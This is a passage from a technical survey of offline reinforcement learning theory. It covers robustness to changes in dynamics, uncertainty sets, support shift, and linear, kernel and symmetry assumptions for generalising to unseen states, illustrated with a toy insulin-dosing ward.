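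Changes in the starting states are also harder to handle here than in an ordinary MDP. The comparator is the best policy that uses only the available readings, and there may be no such policy that is best from every hidden state. The gentle dose, for example, was best for the old mix of patients but wrong for every patient taking unrecorded steroids. The loss can therefore be negative in some hidden states, so multiplying the old loss by the largest ratio of hidden starting states no longer gives a valid bound. The multiplication is valid again if only the frequencies of the first readings change, each reading still implies the same mix of hidden states, and the comparator is the best policy given everything observed so far. A new meter breaks the second condition.

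## What happens when the environment's dynamics change?

A new drug, a different diet or a new group of patients can change how people respond to insulin. The same dose in the same recorded state then leads to different next states. This breaks compliance, the one assumption that Jin and colleagues keep when they drop every assumption about coverage. Compliance requires that, given the records so far, each new reward and next state follow the distribution of the MDP in which the policy will run. Under compliance, staff may choose doses in any way, change their habits as they learn, and leave some doses untried.

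The proof uses compliance in two places. One is the penalty, which must be at least as large as the error in the estimated backup. Let $P$ be the dynamics that produced the records and $P'$ the dynamics where the policy will run. The error is then

$$\big(\widehat{\mathbb B}\hat V-\mathbb B_{P}\hat V\big)+\big(\mathbb B_{P}\hat V-\mathbb B_{P'}\hat V\big)$$

The left bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of records grows. The right bracket is the effect of the change, which does not depend on the number of records. In the two-step ward, the gentle dose had an estimate of 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 and a penalty of 0.1. Suppose one new patient in five goes low after that dose. The true backup is then 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.96, so the error is 0.14, which exceeds the penalty. More old records would shrink the penalty but leave the error at 0.14.

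The dynamics also affect the right-hand side of the bound, which adds up penalties along the comparator's path in the environment where the policy will run. In the discounted toy ward, the gentle dose never led to low glucose, and the comparator had a concentrability coefficient of 1. With more sensitive patients, the same comparator has an occupancy of 0.018 for low glucose. The data contain no records of that state, so the coefficient is infinite.

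*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) includes a lemma that limits how much a policy's occupancy can change. If the dynamics differ by at most $\tau$ in total variation at every state and action, the occupancy changes by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. Total variation is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another. But coverage depends on the ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data's, and a shift of 0.018 onto an unrecorded state is enough to make that ratio infinite.

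### How far can a policy's value move?

The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh. It compares one policy's values under two sets of dynamics. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both environments, and that the dynamics differ by at most $\tau$ everywhere. The rewards cancel, which leaves

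$$V_P^\pi(s)-V_{P'}^\pi(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\mathbb E_{P}V_P^\pi-\mathbb E_{P'}V_P^\pi\big)+\mathbb E_{P'}\big(V_P^\pi-V_{P'}^\pi\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb E_P$ and $\mathbb E_{P'}$ average over the next state. The first part compares the averages of one function under two distributions. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a share $\tau$ of the probability changes the average by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. The second part is at most $\Delta$, the largest gap between the two value functions at any state. Therefore $\Delta\le\gamma\tau/(1-\gamma)+\gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

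$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\,\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma with the same constants. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a $\tau$ of 0.01, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, so a change that affects one transition in a hundred can leave almost no guarantee.

The lemma overstates the damage. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a bound that is tight including constants and grows more slowly than $\tau$. One can see why by running both environments side by side, so that they produce the same next state with probability at least $1-\tau$. After $t$ steps they still agree with probability at least $(1-\tau)^t$, and once they disagree they differ by at most 1 in reward per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

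$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\tau)}$$

One example reaches this limit exactly. Under $P$, the agent stays forever in a state that gives reward 1 at every step, while under $P'$ each step has probability $\tau$ of leading to a state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave.

| Discount factor | Change $\tau$ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Side-by-side bound |
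|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 20 | 38 | 13.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 100 | 990 | 90.8 |

Extending an old guarantee to the new environment requires applying the bound twice, because the comparator may do better than before and the learned policy may do worse. If the learned policy was at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best policy in the old environment, it is at most $\varepsilon+2\Delta$ worse than the best policy in the new one. In the table's first row, this adds 6.4 to the possible loss out of 20.

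These bounds assume the worst at every state. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) and *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead average the one-step errors over the states that the policy visits. The exact relation behind such bounds is

$$V_{P'}^\pi(\rho)-V_{P}^\pi(\rho)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_P^\pi}\Big[\mathbb E_{P'}V_{P'}^\pi-\mathbb E_{P}V_{P'}^\pi\Big]$$

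The occupancy here comes from the old environment, so a change in the dynamics matters only at states and actions the policy visited there. But the values inside the brackets come from the new environment and include values of states the policy may never have reached in the old one.

Suppose the reward is 1 for each reading in range and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the old ward, a patient who arrives high and gets the gentle dose has a value of 9. In the new ward, one in five of these patients goes low. If the policy brings them back into range by the next reading, the value falls to 8.82. If it raises the rate and they stay low, the value falls to 7.2, a drop ten times as large. Nobody in the old records had low glucose, so the hospital can't tell from them which of the two policies it has.

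### Planning for a set of possible dynamics

One response is to choose the policy for a whole set of dynamics in advance. A robust MDP replaces the single $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, usually every set of dynamics within some radius $\sigma$ of the recorded ones. Unlike training on many sampled environments, this approach needs data from only one. The robust value of a policy is its lowest value over the set:

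$$V^{\pi,\mathcal U}(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal U}V_P^\pi(s)$$

If the new ward is in the set, the policy will achieve at least its robust value there, even if nobody knows in advance which member of the set the ward is. However, the policy with the best robust value may do worse than another policy if the dynamics don't change.

Most of this theory assumes that the worst case can differ independently from one state-action pair to the next, a condition called $(s,a)$-rectangularity. The learner can then work backward as in ordinary value iteration, with a robust version of the backup:

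$$Q^{\pi,\mathcal U}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\big[V^{\pi,\mathcal U}(s')\big]$$

Choosing the worst-case dynamics separately for each state and action makes the problem tractable, but it also allows implausible environments. For example, a patient could resist insulin after a low dose and overreact to it after a high one, because each response is the most harmful for that dose. Real patients who are more sensitive to insulin would probably be more sensitive at both doses, so robust values can be lower than the real risk justifies.

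The choice of distance also determines which changes the set can contain. Many theorems use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_{s'}q(s')\log\big(q(s')/p(s')\big)$, where $p$ is the recorded distribution of next states for a given state and action, and $q$ is the altered one. The divergence is infinite if $q$ gives any probability to a next state that $p$ never produces, so a KL set of any finite radius excludes such next states. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026), which fits a model of the dynamics to one fixed dataset and then trains against worst cases around that model, classifies KL and chi-square sets as restricted to the recorded next states, and total-variation and Wasserstein sets as allowing new ones. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the probability moves.

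The table assigns 1 to a next reading in range, 0.3 to a low one, and 0 to a coma, which nobody in the records suffered.

| Dose | Recorded next states | Expected value | Worst case, KL radius 0.105 | Worst case, total-variation radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | All in range | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Bold | 80% in range, 20% low | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The KL set includes wards where the share of patients who go low after the bold dose doubles to 40 per cent, but none where anyone goes low after the gentle dose. The new ward, where one patient in five goes low after the gentle dose, is therefore outside every KL set, and a KL guarantee does not apply to it. The total-variation set includes that ward, but also one where the same 20 per cent fall into a coma instead.

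KL sets can make rare transitions much more likely, but they can't include transitions that originally had zero probability. With a radius of 0.105, a transition's probability can rise from 0.1 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) uses a related version with a penalty proportional to each alternative's KL divergence instead of a fixed radius. The penalty for a new next state is infinite, so this version excludes new states too.

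### What robust coverage requires

A robust learner must estimate worst cases from records of one environment, and the comparator is now the policy with the best robust value. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, measure coverage along that comparator's path under every member of a KL set:

$$C^\star_{\text{rob}}=\max_{s,a,h,\,P\in\mathcal U}\frac{\min\{d_h^{\star,P}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d_h^{b}(s,a)}$$

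The coefficient's numerator is the comparator's occupancy of a state and action at step $h$ under dynamics $P$, capped at $1/S$, and its denominator is how often the data contain that state and action at that step. If the comparator stays the same and $\sigma$ is small enough, the coefficient is infinite in the same cases as its non-robust version, because a KL set adds no new states to the comparator's path. But it can be much larger than the non-robust version, since the worst-case dynamics can make a rare branch of the path common.

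Their algorithm is pessimistic value iteration with the robust backup in place of the ordinary one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss in robust value over $K$ episodes is at most

$$\frac{H^2}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^\star_{\text{rob}}}{P^\star_{\min}K}}$$

where $P^\star_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability on the comparator's path in the old environment. It appears because the worst case can magnify rare transitions, so the learner has to estimate them well. The theorem also requires enough episodes for the rarest recorded transitions to show up. If the rarest state-action pair occurs once in a thousand episodes and its rarest outcome once in a thousand of those, that takes on the order of a million episodes. Without this condition, a real but rare outcome might be missing from the records, and the KL set around the estimate would exclude it.

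The proven guarantees for robust learning require far more data. In the earlier example with 1,000 states, the non-robust rate came to about 16 million transitions. With a radius of 0.1 and a $P^\star_{\min}$ of 0.01, Shi and Chi's robust rate for discounted problems comes to 3.2 trillion. Some of the difference probably comes from the proof, because the formula grows without limit as the radius shrinks to zero, where the problem becomes the non-robust one. For very small radii, Shi and Chi's lower bound is of the same order as the non-robust rate.

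Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to large state spaces and to both KL and total-variation sets. Their algorithm first uses the records to form a set $\widehat{\mathcal P}$ of plausible models of the old environment. It then scores each policy by its worst value over that set and over the uncertainty set around each model:

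$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\widehat{\mathcal P}}\;\min_{\tilde P\in\mathcal U(P)}V^\pi_{\tilde P}(s_1)$$

The outer minimum is the pessimism of the earlier theorems, taken over a set that shrinks as the number of records grows. The inner minimum protects against a change in the environment, and its set stays the same size however many records there are. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) also treats ordinary offline learning as a robust problem, minimising over the dynamics instead of using a fixed estimate of them.

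For total variation sets, Blanchet and colleagues prove a loss bound of order $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, with a further factor for the size of the model family. Here $n$ is the number of episodes, and $C$ is the largest average squared ratio between the comparator's occupancy, under any member of the set, and the data distribution. For KL sets, their general result adds a factor that grows exponentially with $H$.

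They describe this condition as mild because the data only need to cover one policy. That is fair for KL sets, but the condition is much more demanding for total-variation sets that allow new next states. For any state, such a set contains dynamics under which the comparator reaches that state at the second step with probability at least $\sigma$, the set's radius. The data must then include every state at every step after the first, and the action that the comparator takes there. With 1,000 states, at least one has a data probability of 1/1,000 or less, so at a radius of 0.1 the coefficient is at least $0.1^2\times1{,}000=10$ even for an ideal dataset. If the data omit one state, there is no finite bound.

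More recent work has mostly improved the rates. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies KL sets that are independent across states but not across the actions within a state. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of $\max\{1/(p(1-\gamma)),\,1/(1-\gamma)^2\}$, where $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability. This factor is 2,000 when $p$ is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.95. The paper tightens both bounds and proves a lower bound for every radius. Both papers assume a simulator of the old environment that the learner can query at any state and action. A hospital with a fixed archive has no such simulator, so these results do not solve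 its coverage problem.

### Support shift

Total-variation sets seem to require knowledge of states that nobody has recorded, but one can compute the worst case almost entirely from old data. For a value function $V$ and a radius $\sigma$, the worst expected value of the next state is

$$\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\mathbb E_{P}\big[(\eta-V)_+\big]-\sigma\big(\eta-\min_{s}V(s)\big)_+\Big\}$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The expectation uses only the recorded dynamics $P$. Unrecorded states enter through a single number, the lowest value of any state.

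Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, set the lowest value to 0 by assuming a fail state, which gives zero reward and cannot be left under any dynamics in the set. Their example is a robot that collapses and cannot get up. In a hospital ward, the fail state would be death. Their algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration, fits the worst-case backup by regression, so it can handle large state spaces. Its guarantee requires the data to cover the paths of all policies in the old environment, but not in the changed ones. The constants in the bound are large. At a radius of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, with a coverage constant of 10 and a logarithmic factor of 20, the bound falls below the largest possible loss of 20 only after about 15 trillion transitions.

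In tests on a simulated hopping robot, the researchers trained on data from one setting and then changed the stiffness of the leg joints. Their policy's reward stayed almost level at first, then fell more slowly than that of the non-robust policies. The theorem requires far more data than such an experiment uses, so it does not explain this result.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that, without an assumption about the lowest value, learning can be impossible for a learner that can run trials in the old environment but not in the new one. In their example, every episode starts in a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the old dynamics never leave it. A bad state gives no reward, and one of its two actions is more likely to lead back to the good state. A total-variation set around the old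 dynamics includes dynamics that move the agent to the bad state with probability $\sigma$.

Suppose an episode has three steps and $\sigma$ is 0.1. In the bad state, the right action leads back out of it with probability 0.9, and the wrong action does so with probability 0.5. Choosing the wrong action lowers the robust value by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. No trial visits the bad state, so the earlier argument with two environments applies. In at least one of them, the learner loses at least 0.02 per episode on average, even after a million episodes. In longer problems of the same kind, the total loss over $K$ episodes is at least of the order of $\sigma HK$.

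Lu, Zhong and colleagues call this the curse of support shift. It can occur even when the bad state is reachable. If the old dynamics led there with probability $2^{-H}$ per step, every state would count as reachable, but with $H = 28$ steps the learner would see the transition about once in 268 million tries.

An offline dataset can be better than interaction here, because it may include patients who arrived in the bad state. The learner can then find the right action for that state even though no patient now reaches it from the usual start. Records from a more varied mix of starting states can protect against changes in the dynamics as well as in admissions.

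The same paper proves that learning becomes possible if the lowest optimal robust value over all starting states is zero. Every problem with a fail state meets this condition, as do some without one. The worst-case expected value over the total-variation set then equals $1-\sigma$ times the worst case over a smaller set, which contains only dynamics that multiply each recorded probability by at most $1/(1-\sigma)$. In the table of doses, coma has value 0, so the condition holds. At a radius of $\sigma = 0.2$, the smaller set allows the share of patients who go low after the bold dose to rise from 20 to 25 per cent. The expected value is then 0.825, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives 0.66, as in the table.

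The smaller set contains no new states. The factor $1-\sigma$ accounts for them by removing a share $\sigma$ of all future reward at every step. Later rewards then matter less, so a larger radius can make learning easier. Lu, Zhong and colleagues prove a rate that shows this effect. For 1,000 states, ten actions, 28 steps and a target loss of 1, it falls from about 220 million samples at a radius of 0 to about 78 million at 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

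### What the robust value means at an uncovered state

The assumption removes the need to know how to act in new states because the worst of them is a fail state, where no action changes the outcome. If the right action would help in a new state, such as low glucose, the worst case sends the patient to the fail state instead. The policy's behaviour at low glucose therefore has no effect on its robust value, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a policy that handles low glucose well.

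The two policies from the sensitive ward show this. Both give the gentle dose, but one brings low patients back into range and the other keeps them low. With a fail state and a radius of 0.2 at every step, both have a robust value of 2.57. In the new ward they earn 8.82 and 7.2. The robust value is a valid lower bound for both policies, but it is far below what either earns and does not show which is better.

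Still, such a floor is more than an ordinary offline theorem provides. It limits how much reward the policy can lose by entering unrecorded states partway through an episode, even if it does the worst possible thing there. For example, a policy that earns 1 at each of 28 steps in the old environment still earns at least 24.5 in expectation if at most one transition in a hundred changes, and at least 9.5 if up to one in ten changes.

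If a hospital isn't sure its problem has a fail state, it could add an imaginary one to the model. The floor would remain valid, because the calculation would only replace the true lowest value with 0. But the policy might no longer be close to the best one for the real set of environments, and the example with the good and bad states shows that no method can restore that guarantee without data on the bad state.

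The hospital also has to choose the radius, and records from the old ward cannot show how different the new one will be. If the radius is too small, the new ward falls outside the set and the floor does not apply. If it is too large, the floor may be too low to be useful. *RobustRLlib* (2026) tests robust training by comparing 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms, some trained online and some offline, under 220 changes to the environment. The robust algorithms scored higher on average at every level of change, but both groups got worse as the changes grew.

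A robust set offers no additional help for a patient who arrives in a state without records. The set limits how far the new dynamics can differ from the old ones, but nobody has measured the old ones at that state. Shi and Chi set the penalty for every action there to $H$, the largest possible value, so the actions tie, as they do under ordinary pessimism.

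## Which added assumptions extend a guarantee to unseen states?

Two environments that differ only at an unrecorded state produce the same records, so no algorithm can tell them apart. An assumption that ties the unrecorded state to recorded ones can rule out one of the environments. Theorists have assumed that states share features, that the environment has symmetries, or that environments are drawn at random from a common population. These assumptions come from outside the data, and it matters a lot whether the records could show them to be wrong.

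### Shared features

In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a known list of $d$ numbers, its feature vector $\phi(s,a)$. The definition that Jin and colleagues use requires the dynamics and the expected reward to be linear in those numbers:

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle,\qquad \mathbb E[r_h\mid s,a]=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle$$

The learner knows $\phi$ but not $\mu_h$ or $\theta_h$, which are the same for every state and action. The backup of any value function $V$ is then linear too:

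$$(\mathbb B_hV)(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),w_h\rangle,\qquad w_h=\theta_h+\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V(s')$$

So the learner has only $d$ numbers to estimate at each step. It finds them by regression on the recorded transitions, and the result gives an estimate for every state-action pair that has a feature vector, including pairs that were never recorded.

The penalty is $\beta$ times an uncertainty factor:

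$$\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=\lambda I+\sum_{\tau}\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top$$

The sum runs over the recorded episodes $\tau$, and $\lambda$ is a regularisation constant that Jin and colleagues set to 1. In a Bayesian reading of the regression, the factor is the standard deviation of the predicted value given the records. It depends on how often the data contain the directions that make up $\phi(s,a)$, not on how often they contain the state.

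Suppose a hospital believes that the response to a given dose changes linearly with age. For the gentle dose, a 30-year-old has features (1, 0), a 70-year-old has (0, 1), and a 50-year-old has (0.5, 0.5), so the 50-year-old's chance of each next state is halfway between the chances for the other two. The records contain no 50-year-olds and no children.

| Patient given the gentle dose | Features | Both ages recorded 100 times | Only 30-year-olds recorded, 100 times |
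|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years old | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 years old, unseen | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 6 years old, unseen | (1.6, −0.6) | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Any unseen patient, each state treated separately | its own direction | 1 | 1 |

(The definition limits the length of a feature vector to 1, which the 6-year-old's exceeds. Halving the features of all three patients would satisfy the limit. The factors with both ages recorded would barely change, but with only 30-year-olds recorded, the factors of the two unseen ages would fall to about 0.25 and 0.34.)

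The 50-year-old has a smaller factor than the 30-year-old, although the records include no 50-year-olds, because two groups of patients contribute to the estimate. The last row is the tabular case, where each state-action pair has its own feature and only that pair's records count.

Coverage is worse in the other direction. If the hospital had only 200 records of 50-year-olds, the factor for a 30-year-old would be 0.71, because those records determine the sum of the two unknown weights but not their difference.

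The argument with two environments also fails under linearity. It needs the gentle dose to be rewarded for the 50-year-old in one environment and punished in the other, but the rewards recorded at ages 30 and 70 determine the reward at 50, so at most one of the two environments fits the data.

The resulting bound can be informative at an unseen state. With two doses, each with its own pair of age features, $d$ is 4. Ignoring a constant and a logarithm, $\beta$ is $dH$, which is 112 for 28 steps. If every pair on the comparator's path has features like the 50-year-old's, the bound falls below the largest possible loss of 28 once each age has about 25,000 records at each step. Unlike the tabular penalty for an unrecorded pair, the bound keeps shrinking as records accumulate.

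Jin and colleagues' guarantee for every starting state also becomes easier to obtain. In the tabular case it needs data on every state-action pair, but here the data need only cover every feature direction often enough at each step. With four features, 28 steps and a million episodes, the bound of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$ is about 6, compared with a maximum return of 28. With 1,000 states, ten actions and a separate feature for each state-action pair, the same formula gives 784,000.

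### When the features are wrong

The 6-year-old's uncertainty factor of 0.17 should worry the hospital, because it means that under the theory this child counts as nearly as well covered as the adults. The factor is this low because a straight line through two ages gives a prediction for every age.

Suppose the bold dose is worth 0.8 at age 30 and 0.6 at age 70, and the gentle dose is worth 0.6 at both ages. The line predicts 0.92 for the child on the bold dose and 0.6 on the gentle dose. If the bold dose is actually worth 0.1 to a child, the policy loses 0.5 by choosing it over the gentle dose. The features then cannot represent the true backup exactly. More adult records shrink the penalty towards zero but don't reduce this error, so the penalty eventually becomes smaller than the error and the theorem's condition fails.

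The learner could add an allowance for misfit to every penalty. Since the bound is twice the sum of the penalties, an allowance of 0.1 at each of 28 steps raises the bound by 5.6, and collecting more records would not reduce that increase. But someone would have to choose the allowance, and adult records contain no information about how far a child departs from the line.

The hospital can test the features only on the kinds of patients in its records. If those patients are all 30 or 70 years old, a line fits the two averages perfectly whether or not the assumption is true. Records of some 50-year-olds would allow a test, because the assumption is false if their average is far from the midpoint of the other two. Even if the assumption passes, the test covers only ages 30 to 70. The hospital can compute the uncertainty factor exactly, since it knows $\phi$ for every state. It can therefore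 check which unseen patients the features cover, but not whether the features are right for them.

### Similarity instead of features

The kernel version by Jin and colleagues doesn't need a short list of features. A kernel $k(z,z')$ gives the similarity of two state-action pairs, and implies a feature vector that may be infinitely long. The uncertainty factor becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{k(z,z)-u^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}u}{\lambda}}$$

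where the vector $u$ lists the similarities between the pair $z$ and each pair recorded at that step, and the matrix $G$ holds the similarities among the recorded pairs. The simplest case has a single recorded pair that occurs many times. With $\lambda$ at 1 and a similarity of 1 between any pair and itself, the factor for another pair is:

| Similarity to the recorded pair | Factor with 100 records | Factor with unlimited records |
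|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Some uncertainty about a pair that is only similar to the recorded one remains however often the recorded pair is observed, unlike in the linear example. Only records of closer pairs, or of pairs on its other side, can reduce that uncertainty. The assumption is weaker than linearity, and records of one pair give less information about distant pairs, which is an advantage in the child's case.

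The theorem holds for every starting state at once, provided that the backup of any bounded value function belongs to the kernel's family of functions and has a norm of at most $R_QH$. Roughly, a small norm means that the function changes little between similar state-action pairs. The user has to supply $R_Q$, which directly affects the penalty because $\beta$ must be at least $\sqrt2R_QH$.

A cruder version that uses distance directly shows the role of such a constant. Assume the backup changes by at most 0.01 per kilogram of body weight. A 90-kilogram patient is unseen, and the nearest recorded patient weighs 80 kilograms. The hospital can copy that patient's estimates and add $0.01\times10=0.1$ to the penalties. The larger penalties still satisfy the definition of an uncertainty quantifier, so the pessimism theorem applies unchanged. If the recorded penalties were 0.1, the new ones are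 0.2, and the loss on a single decision is at most $2\times0.2=0.4$.

The extra penalty is the same for every action recorded at 80 kilograms, so the heavier patient gets the dose that would suit the lighter one. The assumption adds a limit on the loss, which weakens with distance from the nearest record. For a single reward between 0 and 1, the limit becomes vacuous at 40 kilograms, where the penalty reaches 0.5. Two recorded patients whose outcomes differ by more than the constant allows would refute the assumption. Records cannot confirm it across a gap, because the body's response might change sharply at a weight inside the gap.

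### Does the convex hull protect unseen states?

Neural networks have no explicit list of features, but as their layers widen, training approaches regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits* (2021) uses this connection to analyse a pessimistic network for problems with one decision per patient. The analysis requires much less than data on every action for every kind of patient. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022) uses the same connection to study how the shape of a dataset affects a deep $Q$-function.

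Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, build on that analysis. The convex hull of a dataset is the set of all weighted averages of its points. Here the points are state-action pairs, and the region also includes everything within a certain radius of the hull. For a pair $x$, let $x_D$ be the nearest recorded pair and $D$ the distance between them. Under the neural tangent kernel assumption, the network's outputs satisfy

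$$|Q_\theta(x)-Q_\theta(x_D)|\le C\left(\sqrt{\min(\|x\|,\|x_D\|)}\,\sqrt D+2D\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant. Inside the region, $D$ can be only so large, so the right-hand side has a ceiling. Yao and colleagues call this a safety guarantee.

Since $x$ combines a state with an action, the inequality formally includes unseen states. For example, a 50-year-old lies in the hull of 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds. But both terms on the left are outputs of the network, so the inequality only limits how far the network's estimate can be from its own estimate at the nearest record. This prevents absurdly high values but doesn't limit the distance to the true value. If the network gives the bold dose 0.8 for an adult and 0.8 for a patient whom that dose would harm, the left-hand side is zero even though the second estimate is wrong.

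The hull can also contain large gaps between data points. If every recorded patient weighs either 50 or 150 kilograms, a 90-kilogram patient is inside the hull but 40 kilograms from the nearest record.

Their other guarantee is that the network is uniformly continuous on the region, so small enough changes in the input make only small changes in the output. Any continuous function has this property on any closed and bounded set, regardless of the data. The argument then applies the same property to the true value function, which could be discontinuous where the network is not.

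The training method itself concerns unseen actions. When an unrecorded action is close to a recorded one, the method moves the network's estimate for it towards the estimate for the recorded action in the same state. It creates these unrecorded actions by adding noise to recorded ones, so every state it trains on comes from the data. On 12 datasets from simulated robots, its average score was 70.7, against 58.2 for TD3+BC, a standard method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. This is good evidence about actions near the recorded ones, but it doesn't show what the policy would do for a patient unlike any in the records.

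### Symmetry

Suppose a hospital's records include the bed number. A patient in a newly installed bed is then in an unseen state. If renumbering the beds doesn't affect how patients respond, the hospital can replace the new number with an old one and give the dose the policy would give the same patient in the old bed. The loss in the new bed then equals the loss in the old one, so any guarantee for the old bed also holds for the new one, with no extra term.

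A symmetry can extend a guarantee to unseen states when someone builds it into the policy. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) study whether a neural network can learn a symmetry from examples, and how pessimism affects that learning. Their setting is a contextual MDP, a family of environments from which one, called the context, is drawn at the start of each episode.

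In the main example, Rotational Reacher, a robot arm's shoulder is fixed at some point on a circle. The arm must turn its shoulder and elbow so that its hand reaches the centre. The context is the shoulder's position. Training uses four positions 90 degrees apart, and testing uses other positions on the circle. Rotating the whole scene does not change the best torques, so the optimal $Q$-values are the same at every angle. The symmetry includes all rotations, but the training contexts show only four of them.

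The theorems concern a simplified problem in which an infinitely wide network learns by regression to reproduce given target values on the states that the optimal policy visits in the training contexts. The targets are pessimistic, meaning they never exceed the true $Q$-values, and $\eta$ denotes the largest shortfall. In every training state, the best action's target must be at least $\delta_Q$ above that of any suboptimal action. There is no dataset of rewards and transitions, and the targets are already good enough for optimal behaviour in training, so the theorems isolate the step from recorded contexts to new ones.

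The first theorem assumes that the targets are the same at all four training angles. If $\delta_Q$ is large enough, with high probability the network's highest-valued action is optimal in every test context. The theorem's statement puts no limit on $\eta$.

The proof starts from an earlier result on ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks with different random starting weights. An infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks, trained on all four rotated copies of the data, gives exactly the same output for a state and its copies. For an angle in between, the output can differ by an amount proportional to the distance from the nearest training rotation, measured as the norm of the difference between the rotation matrices. With four rotations, the worst angle is 45 degrees from the nearest one, a distance of 0.77. With eight, the distance would be 0.39. A single network's output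 also differs from the ensemble's, by an amount that is small with high probability. If the two errors add up to less than half of $\delta_Q$, they cannot cause a bad action to rank above the best one.

The proof has a gap in its treatment of $\eta$. The limit on the ensemble's error is proportional to the magnitude of the targets. Weltevrede and colleagues remove the pessimism from this limit by replacing the targets with the true values, on the grounds that pessimistic targets are lower. But a target of −10 is lower than a true value of 1 and has ten times the magnitude. The error limit therefore grows with $\eta$, so the proof doesn't show that any amount of pessimism is harmless. When pessimism lowers only the targets for bad actions, the margin $\delta_Q$ also grows, so a version of the theorem may still hold for networks whose relative error is small enough.

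The second theorem states that mild pessimism with the wrong structure can generalise worse than extreme pessimism with the right structure. The proof uses an example where an agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward, while the other two leave the state unchanged and earn nothing. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the three actions have true values of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 at every angle. The table shows the targets for $\eta = 1$.

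| Angle | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (training) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° (training) | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° (training) | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° (training) | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 45° (test, predicted by the pattern) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.11 |

No target exceeds the true value, and action 1 is best at all four training angles. But the targets for actions 2 and 3 follow a different rotation. The smooth curve through the four values for action 3 rises above 0.9 between 0 and 90 degrees and exceeds 1 at 45 degrees. The agent then keeps picking action 3, which leaves it where it is, so it never collects the reward. Ignoring the network's error, this happens whenever $\eta$ exceeds about 0.48. The full proof also has to bound that error, and it reuses the flawed step.

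Offline learners could easily produce targets with a pattern like this, because their penalties depend on how often the staff tried each action in each state, and the staff's habits need not match any symmetry in the problem.

### The Reacher experiments

Weltevrede and colleagues then trained ordinary finite-width networks on the arm problem. The symmetric targets subtract $\eta$ from every action except the best. The asymmetric targets subtract only 0.01, then add a rotating pattern of size $\eta$ to two of the nine actions. The table gives average returns over 50 runs. The best possible return is about 1.

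| Pessimism $\eta$ | Symmetric: training | Symmetric: test | Asymmetric: training | Asymmetric: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
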